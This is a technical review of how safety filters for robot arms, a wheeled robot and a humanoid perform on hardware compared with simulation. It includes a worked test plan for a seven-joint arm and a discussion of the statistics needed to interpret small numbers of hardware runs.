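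The hardware tests used a Franka FR3 and a policy trained to put a banana in a bowl, with no obstacles in its training data. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supplied the map of occupied space. These sensors also pick up the arm, and a filter that treated the arm as an obstacle would try to move it away from itself. The software therefore deletes readings close to the arm's known position, with an extra 2 cm margin for errors. An obstacle that starts inside this region can also disappear from the map.

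On a cluttered table, the unfiltered arm hit several objects and the filtered one hit none. In another trial, the filtered arm placed the banana twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. Wilkinson and colleagues plot the barrier function's lowest value on each link. These values stayed positive throughout, which means the arm avoided everything on the map, but they don't account for obstacles that the sensors missed. The map also updates 40 times a second, so a ball moving at 2 m/s travels 5 cm between updates. Wilkinson and colleagues don't report the number of runs, so the trials show that the system can work on a real arm but not how reliably it works.

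### A wheeled robot with matching safety scores

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, report almost identical safety scores in simulation (99.1% for a TurtleBot3) and on hardware (99.2% over 500 trials with a Clearpath Jackal). This is the wheeled-robot match mentioned earlier, but it applies to a calculated score, not to collisions. The collision rate rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8.0% on hardware, about 40 of the 500 trials, and task success fell from 98.3% to 90.0%.

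The study tests a conservatively trained policy without a runtime filter. Training penalised the policy whenever it came within 0.5 m of an obstacle and limited the average penalty in the worst 10% of runs. The team then checked the policy in the states the robot had visited. For each state, software calculated the range of speeds and turning rates the policy could command if its inputs were slightly wrong. It took nine combinations from this range, simulated the robot's motion for one control step, and passed the state if the robot stayed more than 0.4 m from every obstacle. The safety score is the percentage of states that passed. The check takes about 2.5 seconds per state, which is far too slow to run while the robot moves.

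A score based on states changes little when collisions become more common, because most states in a collision run are still safe. On the Jackal, 91.0% of the states in collision runs passed, compared with 99.9% in successful runs. If all runs were equally long, a collision rate of 8% would lower the overall score by only about 0.7 percentage points. States in successful runs also passed slightly more often on hardware than in simulation (99.6%), which offset part of the loss.

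The check also transfers easily from simulation to hardware, since it uses the same neural network, kind of motion model and assumed input error in both. He and colleagues attribute the lower task success to the difficulties of physical deployment, including sensor noise and motor delays. The check does not measure these difficulties, though they can bring the robot into different states. It also looks only one control step ahead, so a state can pass even if a collision has become unavoidable.

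The range of forward speeds the policy might command in a given state was 0.020 m/s wide on the robot and 0.019 m/s wide in simulation, so its output was about equally sensitive to small input errors in both. Conservative training probably contributed to this. The collision rate is still the better measure of how often the robot hits things. The size of the increase in that rate is uncertain, because the simulated rate varied by several percentage points between training runs and the Jackal is larger than the TurtleBot3.

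### Tests near people

Römer and colleagues ran their path-consistent braking filter in three tasks near people. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks in a box while a person removed green ones from the same table. In the handover task, it took a block from a person's moving hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into a mouth and withdrew it. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

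They recorded 30 runs for each combination of task, policy and filter setting. They tested a diffusion policy on all three tasks and also a VLA policy on the handover task.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time steps in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, VLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
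| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

No violations occurred with the filter on, so every completed task counted as a safe success. Without the filter, every run contained a violation, so none counted as a safe success. The unfiltered robot was in violation for 56% of time steps on average.

A violation means that the arm and a person could have made contact while the arm had too much energy. For sorting, any motion is too much when contact is possible, whereas handover and feeding allow contact below an energy limit. A hand that passes near the moving arm can therefore cause a violation without any contact, so these figures do not mean that the unfiltered arm was hitting people for more than half of the time.

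The filter's record of zero violations mainly confirms that the software ran fast enough and always had a verified stop available, because before each step the filter checks the same condition that defines a violation. The record does not show whether the assumed limits on a person's speed and on measurement errors were correct. The paper reports no measured contact forces. An independent record of the smallest distance between the arm and the person, or of the force in the tasks that allow contact, would be useful.

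The evidence on task success does not depend on this definition. In the sorting task, a CBF filter that steered the arm away from the hand completed 43% of runs, compared with 80% for braking. The gap was larger in simulation, where the arm worked near a moving sphere. There, the CBF filter, which also changed the arm's path, completed 4% of runs and braking completed 69%, averaged over three tasks with 100 runs each. The hardware comparison covers only one task and one CBF design, and it favours braking because a braked arm can continue once the person moves away.

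A humanoid that has just been pushed may not be able to brake safely, because it has to step or fall. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for this case on a Unitree G1 with 29 joints. A neural network estimates how far any part of the robot will enter a protected region, such as the space around a person. If the robot can avoid the region, the filter changes the command as little as possible. Otherwise, it tries to keep the intrusion small. Falling does not count as a safety failure as long as the robot stays out of the region.

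In simulated walking, the learned filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.37% to 99.95% across 4,096 runs. When the robot was pushed at the start of each run, the filter raised the share from 21.53% to 85.45%. It sometimes made the robot fall away from the region instead of keeping its balance. A simpler CBF filter that adjusted only the walking velocity did almost as well in the push test, at 84.52%.

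On the real G1, boxes took the place of a person. The robot stayed upright after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues call these demonstrations qualitative and provide no safety statistics or measurements of the effects of sensor noise and delay. Delay could matter a great deal because the laser scanner updates ten times a second and the filter reuses each scan until the next one arrives. A robot that falls towards a person at 1 m/s moves 10 cm between scans.

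The table below lists the hardware tests and their simulated counterparts. Where a cell gives a change, the first figure is without a filter and the second is with one.

| Study and real robot | Obstacle on hardware | Hardware runs | Criterion | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, SO-101 arm | Bottle or box carried by hand | 16 per controller | Displacement over 1 mm in simulation, observed contact on hardware | Collisions: 65.62% to 27.27% | Contacts: 11 to 3 runs |
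| Hu and colleagues, Franka Panda | Objects on a table | Not stated | Displacement over 1 mm in simulation, video on hardware | Collision-free runs: 17.1% to 68.9% | No counts |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, Franka FR3 | Clutter, a person and a ball | Not stated | Real overlap or displacement in simulation, observation and calculated clearance on hardware | Collision-free runs: 23.1% to 91.2% | No collisions reported with the filter, no rates |
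| He and colleagues, Clearpath Jackal, no filter | Obstacles in a laboratory | 500 | Collision during a run | Collisions: 1.7% | Collisions: 8.0% |
| Römer and colleagues, Franka FR3 | Hands and a printed face | 30 per task, policy and setting | Breach of the filter's safety condition | Task success: 70% to 69–72% | Time in violation: 56% to 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Unitree G1 | Boxes in place of a person | Not stated | Any part of the robot inside the protected region | Safe runs: 80.37% to 99.95% walking, 21.53% to 85.45% after a push | Qualitative only |

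## How to set up a hardware test of a safety filter

Most of the gaps in these hardware tests come from choices researchers made before the first run, such as which controllers to compare and how to decide whether the arm touched something. A written protocol can prevent many of these gaps. Some of the steps below come from published practice and others are proposals, and the worked plan at the end labels each step as one or the other.

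### A claim the test can refute

To be testable, a safety claim needs a constraint, a threshold and the operating conditions. "The filter keeps the arm safe" is therefore too vague. A testable version is "At joint speeds up to 1 rad/s and with up to 1 kg in the gripper, joint 4 never goes more than 1° past its limit." The team should write down the claim and the rule for counting violations before the first run.

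*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes how three of its authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else score the runs, which makes ambiguous criteria easier to spot.

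The unfiltered controller must then break the limit under the same conditions. The Kinova's policy broke it from an unfamiliar starting posture, but a scripted command is more dependable. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a mobile robot received a constant command to accelerate forwards at 2 m/s² along a hallway full of obstacles. An operator also deliberately steered it at tree trunks in a forest. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an operator steered a humanoid's hand at an obstacle, then repeated the motion three times.

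A test should include both scripted commands and commands from a learned policy, because only the policy reacts to the filter. When the filter holds a joint back, the policy receives sensor readings that may never have appeared in its training, and it may push harder against the limit.

A single run can also test several constraints in turn. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) used a simulated path with four 30-second phases, designed to activate different constraints. Parts of the path were impossible to follow safely, so the study measured tracking error only on the rest, to avoid penalizing a filter for not following the unsafe parts.

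Choosing starting states by their results can make a useless filter look effective. Suppose an unfiltered policy breaks a limit in half of its runs, at random, whatever the starting state. A team tries 20 starting states, keeps the ten that produced a violation, and uses those ten runs as its baseline. The baseline violation rate is then 100%, but repeating the runs would give about 50%, so a filter that did nothing would appear to halve the violations. The team should therefore use pilot runs only to choose the starting states, then run the unfiltered policy again from those states, alongside the filtered runs, to get the baseline.

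### Breaking limits without breaking the robot

The first checks need no motors. *Hardware Safety Layers* recommends testing the safety software in isolation by sending it a command that is not a number, sending a joint target outside the permitted range, and cutting the policy's feed mid-run. The software should reject the first, clamp the second, and enter its safe state after the third.

The safest way to test a joint limit is to have the filter enforce a test limit well inside the manufacturer's, so that an unfiltered arm can cross it and still have room to stop. The gap between the two limits must cover the distance the joint travels before the hardware stop takes effect, plus the braking distance. At 1 rad/s, with a delay of 50 milliseconds and braking at 5 rad/s², this is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 rad, or 8.6°. A policy trained on the full range will often cross the test limit in ordinary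 motions.

The disadvantage is that the gravity load at the test limit differs from the load at the real limit. After the filter passes at the test limit, a few filtered runs should approach the real limit slowly.

The first obstacles can be virtual. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a seven-joint Flexiv arm against an obstacle that existed only in software, so the arm could pass through it without damage. Such a test leaves out perception, because the exact position of a virtual obstacle is already known. The next step is a soft object, such as the balloon in the OptLayer experiment or the boxes that Zhang and colleagues used in place of a person. A gripper moving at 0.25 m/s travels 28 mm after the stop triggers if the stop takes 50 milliseconds to act and the arm then brakes at 2 m/s². A foam obstacle has to compress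 by at least that much.

Tests should begin at low speed, but passing at low speed only justifies testing at a higher speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at a quarter of full speed the arm needs a sixteenth of the distance to stop. On hardware, the Flexiv arm ran under stricter speed limits than in simulation, and all three controllers kept similar average distances from the obstacle. The study attributes this similarity to the slower motion.

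A walking robot also needs an overhead tether, slack enough not to help it balance. A force sensor in the line will show whether the tether took any weight before the robot fell. If it did, the run doesn't count as unaided walking.

The hardware stop must work without the filter's software and keep its own log. If the stop triggers before the joint reaches the violation threshold, the run contains no violation, but this is not evidence that the filter works. Unlike the extra safety layer in the air hockey competition, the stop should not change commands before it ends the run.

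### Which controllers to compare

Each constraint needs four controllers:

- **No filter** shows whether the test challenges the constraint.
- **Clipping** clamps each joint target to its range and caps the torque. It shows whether a few lines of code would have done the same job, which the H1 hardware test left open.
- **The full filter** is the controller under test.
- **The filter with one part removed** shows whether that part contributes anything.

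*Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) reports an example of the last comparison on a PUMA 500 arm. The filter had to keep the end of the arm on one side of a virtual wall while the arm carried 1, 1.5 or 2 kg. The researchers first tested the filter with only a rough model of the arm, then added an estimate of the disturbance, and finally added a bound on the error of that estimate.

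| Version of the filter | Closest approach to the wall with payloads |
|---|---|
| Rough model only | 5.9 mm clear |
| With disturbance estimate | 0.37 mm past the wall |
| With disturbance estimate and error bound | 26.1 mm clear |

On these figures, the simplest filter beats the one with the disturbance estimate. The simplest filter's modelling errors may have happened to push the arm away from the wall. The researchers then applied a constant 6 volts to the waist motor, which pushed the arm towards the wall. The arm crossed the wall with the simplest filter but not with the complete one. Removing part of a filter is therefore informative only if the test includes the disturbance that part is meant to handle.

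*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) made the same kind of comparison on a platform that moved 5 cm to each side once a second. The system violated its safety constraint only when the filter ran without its robustness margin.

In the runs with no filter and the runs with clipping, the safety filter should still compute its corrections in the background, without sending them to the robot. All four controllers then have the same computing load and delay. The log also records where the filter would have intervened.

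### Matched runs on the robot and in the simulator

A real robot never starts twice from exactly the same state, and its surroundings change between sessions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same starting arrangements. If the team had tested one policy before the change and another after it, the second would have looked far worse for reasons unrelated to the policy.

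Mixing the controllers' trials makes changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention affect all of them about equally. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a procedure in which every policy runs once from a given starting state, in random order, before the team moves on to the next state. The operator doesn't know which policy is running. *CLIFT* (2026) adds a fixed set of starting layouts that the team reuses for every policy and every later version. When a safety filter visibly brakes the arm, the operator may guess which controller is running, so instruments should do as much of the scoring as possible.

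The same trials should then run in the simulator, with the same starting states, commands, logging rate and counting software. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) repeated its simulated tests on a real soft limb, both without a filter and with the filter set to three levels of caution. With the filter, the limb stayed within the force limit at all three levels, in simulation and on hardware. Without it, the limb exceeded the limit on hardware.

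The Flexiv study shows what can go wrong when the settings differ. It compared a planner alone, the same planner followed by a safety filter, and the same planner required to end each plan in a state that a neural network rates as safe. The table gives the share of runs without a collision when all three looked 12 steps ahead.

| Controller | Simulator, 100 starts | Robot, 10 starts |
|---|---|---|
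| Planner with safety condition | 84% | 80% |
| Plain planner | 83% | 30% |
| Plain planner with safety filter | 90% | 40% |

The filter had the best result in simulation but prevented fewer than half of the collisions on the robot. This gap of 50 percentage points may not come entirely from the move to a real robot, because the hardware runs also had stricter speed limits, a task time of 5 seconds instead of 15, and a control step of 50 milliseconds instead of 40. The payload weighed 7.5 kg, while the model behind the safety estimate assumed 6.8 kg. More simulated runs with the hardware settings would separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the real robot.

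### Faults to inject

Most of the filter's assumptions hold in normal runs, so testers need to introduce faults deliberately to measure how far each assumption can fail before the robot breaks a limit.

| Fault | How to inject it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Added payload | Attach a known mass within the arm's rating and leave it out of the filter's model | Whether the joint still brakes as planned under model error |
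| Steady push | Add a constant motor torque towards the limit | Whether the filter compensates for a force it does not expect |
| Delay | Hold back sensor readings or commands by 10, 20 and 40 ms | How much of the safety margin old data uses up |
| Dropped readings | Discard a fixed share of readings, or all of them for 100 ms | Whether the software detects missing data or carries on with old values |
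| Shifted readings | Add a fixed offset to a joint angle or to the obstacle's position | Whether the filter's log looks safe while the robot breaks the real limit |
| Forced infeasibility | Lower the torque the filter may use, or place virtual boxes so that their margins overlap | What the fallback does |

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) used automated fault injection to test the safety mechanisms of the RAVEN II surgical robot. The software derived faults from a list of hazards and stored each fault's settings with the robot's trajectory and any detected errors. The study also warns that one type of injector adds too much delay for software with strict timing. A laboratory should therefore check that its injector doesn't change the robot's behaviour when it is switched on with the fault size set to zero.

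Faults that could wreck a real arm, such as the loose joints and complete actuator shutdowns simulated in *Failing Gracefully* (2026), should be tested only in simulation. Sensor faults are easier to reproduce safely. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) places a small program between the sensor and the rest of the software to add noise to laser readings or drop a set percentage of them. That study also used simulation, but the same setup would work on a real robot.

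The log should record both the fault the test requested and the fault the software received. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) requested sensor delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds in simulated tests. The buffer held only 0.5 seconds of past readings, so all three settings produced the same 0.5-second delay. Without a record of the actual delay, the results would have suggested that the robot tolerated a delay of 1.5 seconds.

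*Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) points out that redundancy in a robot's software can also mask a delay, and that targeted delays may reveal more than constant ones. For a joint limit, a sensible target is the last few degrees before the limit, where the filter is braking.

Increasing the severity of each fault in steps until the robot exceeds its limit gives more information than passing a test at one severity. The team can then compare the result with a prediction, such as the overshoot of at most 0.02 rad calculated earlier for a 20-millisecond delay at 1 rad/s. A larger overshoot would suggest a second problem, such as a missed control step.

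### What to measure

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of runs with a violation, and events per second under a stated counting rule |
| Depth | Furthest distance past the limit, in degrees, rad/s, N·m or mm |
| Duration | Total time past the limit, and the longest single stretch |
| Hardware stops | Number, time, cause and the robot's state at that moment |
| Filter interventions | Share of steps the filter changed, and the size of the changes |
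| Infeasible steps | Number, longest unbroken series, and the command the robot executed instead |
| Computation time | Longest time in any run, and number of missed deadlines |
| Task success | Share of runs that meet the written criterion |
| Safe-success | Share of runs that meet it without a violation |

Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest scoring depth automatically with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about recorded data, such as "whenever the gripper touches something, it is above a given height". Software computes a score that is positive when a run obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't, and the size of the score shows by how much. For a single joint limit, the score is the smallest remaining distance to the limit.

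A score that combines several quantities can be hard to interpret. In a bowl-pushing test, runs without contact scored around 80 and runs with contact around 0, mainly because the contact sensor's readings were numerically far larger than the heights. It is better to score each constraint separately, in its own units.

An intervention count needs a threshold too, since a solver may change a command by a negligible amount. Agarwal found that the filter corrected about a quarter of control steps, and that this share barely depended on the threshold. The threshold may matter more for other filters.

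Computation time is often reported as an average, which hides the slowest steps, the ones that matter. For the H1, Muraccioli and colleagues report a mean and a standard deviation but no maximum. Agarwal reports that 99% of filter steps took 2.2 milliseconds or less. That filter runs 20 steps a second, so the remaining 1% is one step every five seconds. At the H1's 400 steps a second, it would be four steps every second.

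The measurement should also cover the whole loop. In Agarwal's system, computation averages 20.3 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control step. But if the software waits for each new batch of actions from the policy, the loop stalls for about 177 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels about 18 cm in that time.

### Who judges a violation

A test should not rely only on the filter's own model to detect violations, because an error in the model affects the filter and the score in the same way. If an encoder reads 2° too low, the filter lets the joint go 2° past its limit and the log contains no violation. When the test injects such an offset, only the filter should receive the shifted reading, and the scoring software should use the original.

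An outside instrument provides an independent check only if the controller doesn't use its readings. In *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the controller relied on readings from the external positioning system that tracked the robot. If those readings were wrong, both the robot's motion and any score based on them would be wrong too.

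Several instruments can do the job:

- **Joint angle:** motion-capture markers on the links on either side of the joint.
- **Distance to an obstacle:** motion-capture markers on the arm and the obstacle, combined with measured shapes. These should not be the shapes in the filter's own files.
- **Contact:** a force plate under the obstacle, which registers a touch by any part of the arm. The soft-limb study used a force plate to check its force limit. Kress-Gazit and colleagues attached a contact sensor to the end of the arm, which would miss a collision with the elbow.
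- **Torque:** a torque sensor in the joint that the filter does not read, or a force sensor between the arm and a fixed object.
- **Anything else:** video from a fixed camera, scored by someone who doesn't know which controller was running.

The instrument's measurement error has to be smaller than the threshold. If two markers sit 200 mm apart on each link and each marker's position is wrong by up to 0.5 mm, the direction of each link is wrong by up to 0.3° and the joint angle by up to 0.6°. This is accurate enough for a 1° threshold but not for a 0.5° one.

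The instrument's clock should also be synchronized with the robot's. An offset between them doesn't change the measured depth of a violation, but it can make the violation appear to follow the wrong command.

### A plan for a seven-joint arm

Suppose a torque-controlled arm has a learned policy that moves the tip of the gripper to a target. The manufacturer limits joint 4 to 140°. The laboratory wants to test two claims about its filter, with joint speeds up to 1 rad/s and gripper speeds up to 0.25 m/s:

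1. Joint 4 never goes more than 1° past a test limit of 120°.
2. No part of the arm touches a box 200 mm wide.

The table gives the main settings and where each comes from.

| Part of the plan | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Filter's designer writes them, someone else scores | Published: Kress-Gazit and colleagues |
| Joint limits | Test limit at 120°, hardware stop at 130°, manufacturer's limit at 140° | Proposal |
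| Box | Virtual box first, then a foam box of the same size in the same place, located by camera | Virtual obstacles are published practice, the sequence is a proposal |
| Speed | A quarter, half, then full speed; only full-speed runs count | Proposal |
| Commands | Learned policy in the main runs, scripted moves into each limit beforehand | Commands chosen to be unsafe are published practice, using both is a proposal |
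| Controllers | No filter, clipping, full filter, filter without its disturbance estimate | Each is published practice, requiring all four on hardware is a proposal |
| Filter in the background | Active in every unfiltered or clipped run | Proposal |
| Order | All four controllers from each start, in random order, with the operator unaware of which is running | Published: *The Gaussian Is Enough* |
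| Simulator | Same starts, once with the filter's model and once with measured mass and delay | Repeating the tests is published practice, the second version is a proposal |
| Outside judges | Markers on the arm, force plate under the foam box | Force plate is published practice, marker layout is a proposal |

The 10° between the hardware stop and the manufacturer's limit covers the 8.6° stopping distance calculated above. The arm must be able to reach every target with joint 4 inside the test limit, by holding the wrist at a different angle. Otherwise even a perfect filter would fail every task. The box blocks the direct route to the target, but another route exists.

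Four controllers need 240 runs in total, with 20 starts each for the joint limit, the virtual box and the foam box. At three minutes a run, this takes 12 hours. Testing the full filter with six faults, each at three levels with five starts per level, adds 90 runs, or four and a half hours. In a later section, we calculate how much can be concluded from 20 runs.

Before the main runs, the team uses scripted moves to confirm that each limit can be exceeded safely. For the joint, the script sends an unfiltered target of 125° at low speed. The joint should pass the test limit by about 5° and stop without triggering the hardware stop. If the markers and the encoder disagree by more than 0.6° during this move, the team has to fix the measurement before starting the main runs.

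The main runs fill the following table. Each cell holds the simulator's result, then the robot's.

| Result | No filter | Clipping | Filter without disturbance estimate | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint runs with a violation, of 20 | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Furthest past 120° | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Total time past 120° | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Runs that entered the virtual box, of 20 | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
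| Runs that touched the foam box, of 20 | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Hardware stops, of 60 runs | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Steps changed by the filter, or that it would have changed | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Infeasible steps | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Longest computation and missed deadlines | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Task success, of 60 | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
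| Safe-success, of 60 | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |

The fault runs need their own table, showing the smallest fault at which the robot broke a limit and how far past the limit it went.

The team should also decide in advance how to interpret the results. If the unfiltered robot breaks the joint limit in fewer than, say, 15 of 20 runs, the starts are too easy, and the team should choose new ones before looking at the filtered results. If clipping does as well as the full filter on the joint limit, the test has shown no benefit from the filter's more complex calculation for that constraint, although it may still be needed for the box.

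If the robot avoids the virtual box but touches the foam one, the filter probably has a perception problem, since the two boxes have the same size and position. If the real robot breaks a limit that it respects in the first simulation, a similar violation in the second simulation points to the payload or the delay. If the second simulation shows no such violation either, the cause is something that neither simulation includes, such as friction or a motor that delivers less torque than the filter requests.

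## How much a given number of hardware runs can show

Suppose the full filter in this plan completes its 20 joint-limit runs without a violation. A filter that fails in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of doing the same (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). A clean record therefore limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

### Runs without a failure

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is approximately

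p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly too high for small *n*.

| Runs without a failure | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Twenty clean runs therefore support the claim that the filter fails in less than about 14% of runs like these.

For violations that can happen at any moment, the bound on the rate depends on the time tested instead of the number of runs. If none occur, the bound is 3 divided by that time. The filtered H1 had no joint position violations in about a minute, which is compatible with a rate of up to three a minute, or 180 an hour. The unfiltered robot had about one violation in its minute of testing, so a filter that did nothing would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of a minute without violations. Showing that violations occur less than once per 1,000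 hours takes 3,000 hours without one, or 125 days of continuous operation. If one violation occurs, the test must last about 4,700 hours.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions in the claim. A minute of slow drifting provides little evidence about fast walking, whatever bound the rule gives. The failure rate must also stay constant. Thirty new robots could complete 3,000 hours by running for 100 hours each, but those runs would not reveal a gearbox that wears out after 1,000 hours. If the instruments detect only 80% of violations, the bound rises by a quarter.

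Finally, the filter must not change during the count. Suppose a filter fails in 10% of runs, and a team tests it in five rounds of 20 new runs, adjusting it between rounds. If none of the adjustments helps, there is still a 48% chance that at least one round has no failures. The team should discard the runs it used for tuning and start a new count with the final version.

### Intervals for the published counts

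When some runs fail, an exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of failure rates consistent with the count. At the upper end of the interval, the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 2.5%, and at the lower end, the chance of seeing that many or more is 2.5%. The table gives these intervals for three of the hardware tests described earlier, assuming that all runs are independent.

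| Result | Count | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, contact with filter | 3 of 16 | 19% | 4–46% |
| SO-101, contact without filter | 11 of 16 | 69% | 41–89% |
| Flexiv, collision-free with safety filter | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |
| Flexiv, collision-free with safety condition in planner | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| Jackal, collision | 40 of 500 | 8% | 6–11% |

The two SO-101 intervals overlap, but the filter may still have had an effect. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. The arm touched the obstacle in 14 of the 32 runs. If the filter made no difference, those 14 contacts would be split at random between the two groups, and the chance of three or fewer in the filtered group would be 0.6%. Including equally extreme results in the other direction gives a *p*-value of about 0.01.

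The data therefore support a benefit, but its size is uncertain. The observed reduction is 50 percentage points, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 71 points. At the lower end, the filter would prevent a contact in only about one run in six.

Agarwal says these counts were not tested for significance because there were few runs and a person carried the obstacle by hand. The second reason is more serious, because Fisher's test allows for a small sample but cannot separate the filter's effect from a difference in how the person moved the obstacle.

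On the Flexiv arm, the planner with the safety condition had 8 collision-free runs out of 10, and the planner with the filter had 4 out of 10. The *p*-value for this difference is 0.17, which does not establish whether the planner with the safety condition is better on hardware. However, the filter's 90% in simulation is far outside the interval for its hardware result, so chance alone is a poor explanation for that gap.

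### Runs that are not independent

Two runs in the same scene share the same objects, layout and lighting. If the obstacle stands where the elbow always hits it, repeating the run 48 times will produce 48 collisions but identify only one problem. With *m* runs in each scene and a correlation *r* between runs in the same scene, *n* runs give about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. Each of Agarwal's simulated conditions had 624 runs in 13 scenes, or 48 per scene. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce these to the equivalent of about 109 independent runs.

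Agarwal therefore calculates the difference between the filtered and unfiltered runs within each scene, averages these differences across scenes, and treats each scene as one observation. A permutation test swaps the labels "filtered" and "unfiltered" in every possible combination of scenes, which gives 8,192 combinations for thirteen scenes. If the filter has no effect, each combination is equally likely, so the *p*-value is the share of combinations that give an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

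The same method could not have produced a significant result on the SO-101. Its 16 runs per controller covered four tasks, which allow only 16 combinations. Even if the filter had helped in every task, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value would be 2/16, or 0.125. It would have been better to spread the same number of runs over more tasks, with fewer repetitions of each.

Repeated runs on the Jackal may also not be independent. In simulation, He and colleagues evaluated five separately trained policies on ten fixed start-goal pairs. On the real robot, they report a collision rate of 8.0% with a spread of 4.0 percentage points. If that is the spread across five policies, as in their simulated results, the 95% interval for the average policy is about 3% to 13%, twice as wide as the interval that treats all 500 runs as independent.

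Violations within one run can be even more closely related, because a single landing can push several of the H1's joints over their speed limits. The run with the Torque Task had about 48 velocity violations. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the expected count in a run of that length would be about 35 to 64. If they came in bursts of four, there were only 12 independent events, and the interval would be about 25 to 84. The analyst can group violations by stride, but this doesn't capture differences between sessions, such as a warmer motor or a different floor. Measuring those differences requires separate runs, and the H1 had only one per controller.

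A paired design makes dependence between runs useful. Both controllers start from the same states, and the analysis compares their results at each start, which removes the effect of some starts being harder than others. Suppose the unfiltered arm touches the box from 12 of 20 starts and the filtered arm from only 6 of those 12. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a *p*-value of 0.11. A paired analysis of the same 40 runs gives much clearer evidence. It uses only the six starts where the results differ, and the filter did better in all six. If each difference were equally likely to favour either controller, all six would favour the same one with a probability of 2/64, or 0.03.

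### Showing that a filter does no harm

On the SO-101, the robot completed its task in 13 of 16 runs without the filter and 11 of 16 with it. The difference is not significant (*p* is about 0.7), but the 95% interval for the filter's effect extends from a gain of 17 percentage points to a loss of 40, so these runs do not show that the filter leaves performance unchanged.

Equivalence testing assumes that an important difference exists unless the data rule it out. The team chooses the largest difference it would consider unimportant, then claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The interval is usually 90% because equivalence testing combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against too large a loss and one against too large a gain. For a filter, the test against a loss is normally enough, which is the non-inferiority test from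 the Kinova experiment.

Agarwal set an equivalence margin of ±3 percentage points before the simulated experiments. Average task success fell slightly with the filter. The confidence interval for the change included zero, so the fall was not statistically significant, but the interval also extended beyond the margin, so the results did not show equivalence either. It therefore remains unknown whether the filter changes average task success by more than 3 points.

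The margin largely determines how many runs are needed. With a success rate of about 62%, independent runs and no observed difference, a margin of ±3 points requires about 1,400 runs per controller. A margin of ±20 points requires only 32, but a filter that ruins almost a fifth of all tasks would pass. Pairing can reduce these numbers. Continuous measurements such as tracking error usually need fewer runs than a count of successes, which helps explain how Muraccioli and colleagues could support a margin of 0.5 mm with only ten cycles.

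Their two-second margin for survival time on uneven ground was about 20% of the typical survival time. They used it only to compare versions of the filter and its fallbacks, not to compare the filtered robot with the unfiltered one.

### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, while real runs are unbiased but expensive. A few paired runs, made from the same start in both settings, can measure the simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this idea to estimate how well a policy performs on a real arm. In its simplest form, the estimate is

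μ = (average of N simulated runs) + (average of real − simulated over n pairs)

Suppose a filter violates a limit in 5% of 2,000 simulated runs. The team then makes 20 paired runs, in which the real robot has four violations and the simulator has two. The average difference is (4 − 2)/20, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5% + 10% = 15%. The real runs alone would give 20%, which is higher because the 20 starts were harder than average. The simulator had violations in 10% of them, compared with 5% overall.

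The value of the correction depends on whether violations occur in the same runs in simulation as on the robot. If both simulated violations occurred from starting conditions where the robot also had one, the standard error of the estimate is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the real runs alone. If they occurred from other starting conditions, the estimate is still 15%, but its standard error is 12 points, so adding the simulated data makes it less precise.

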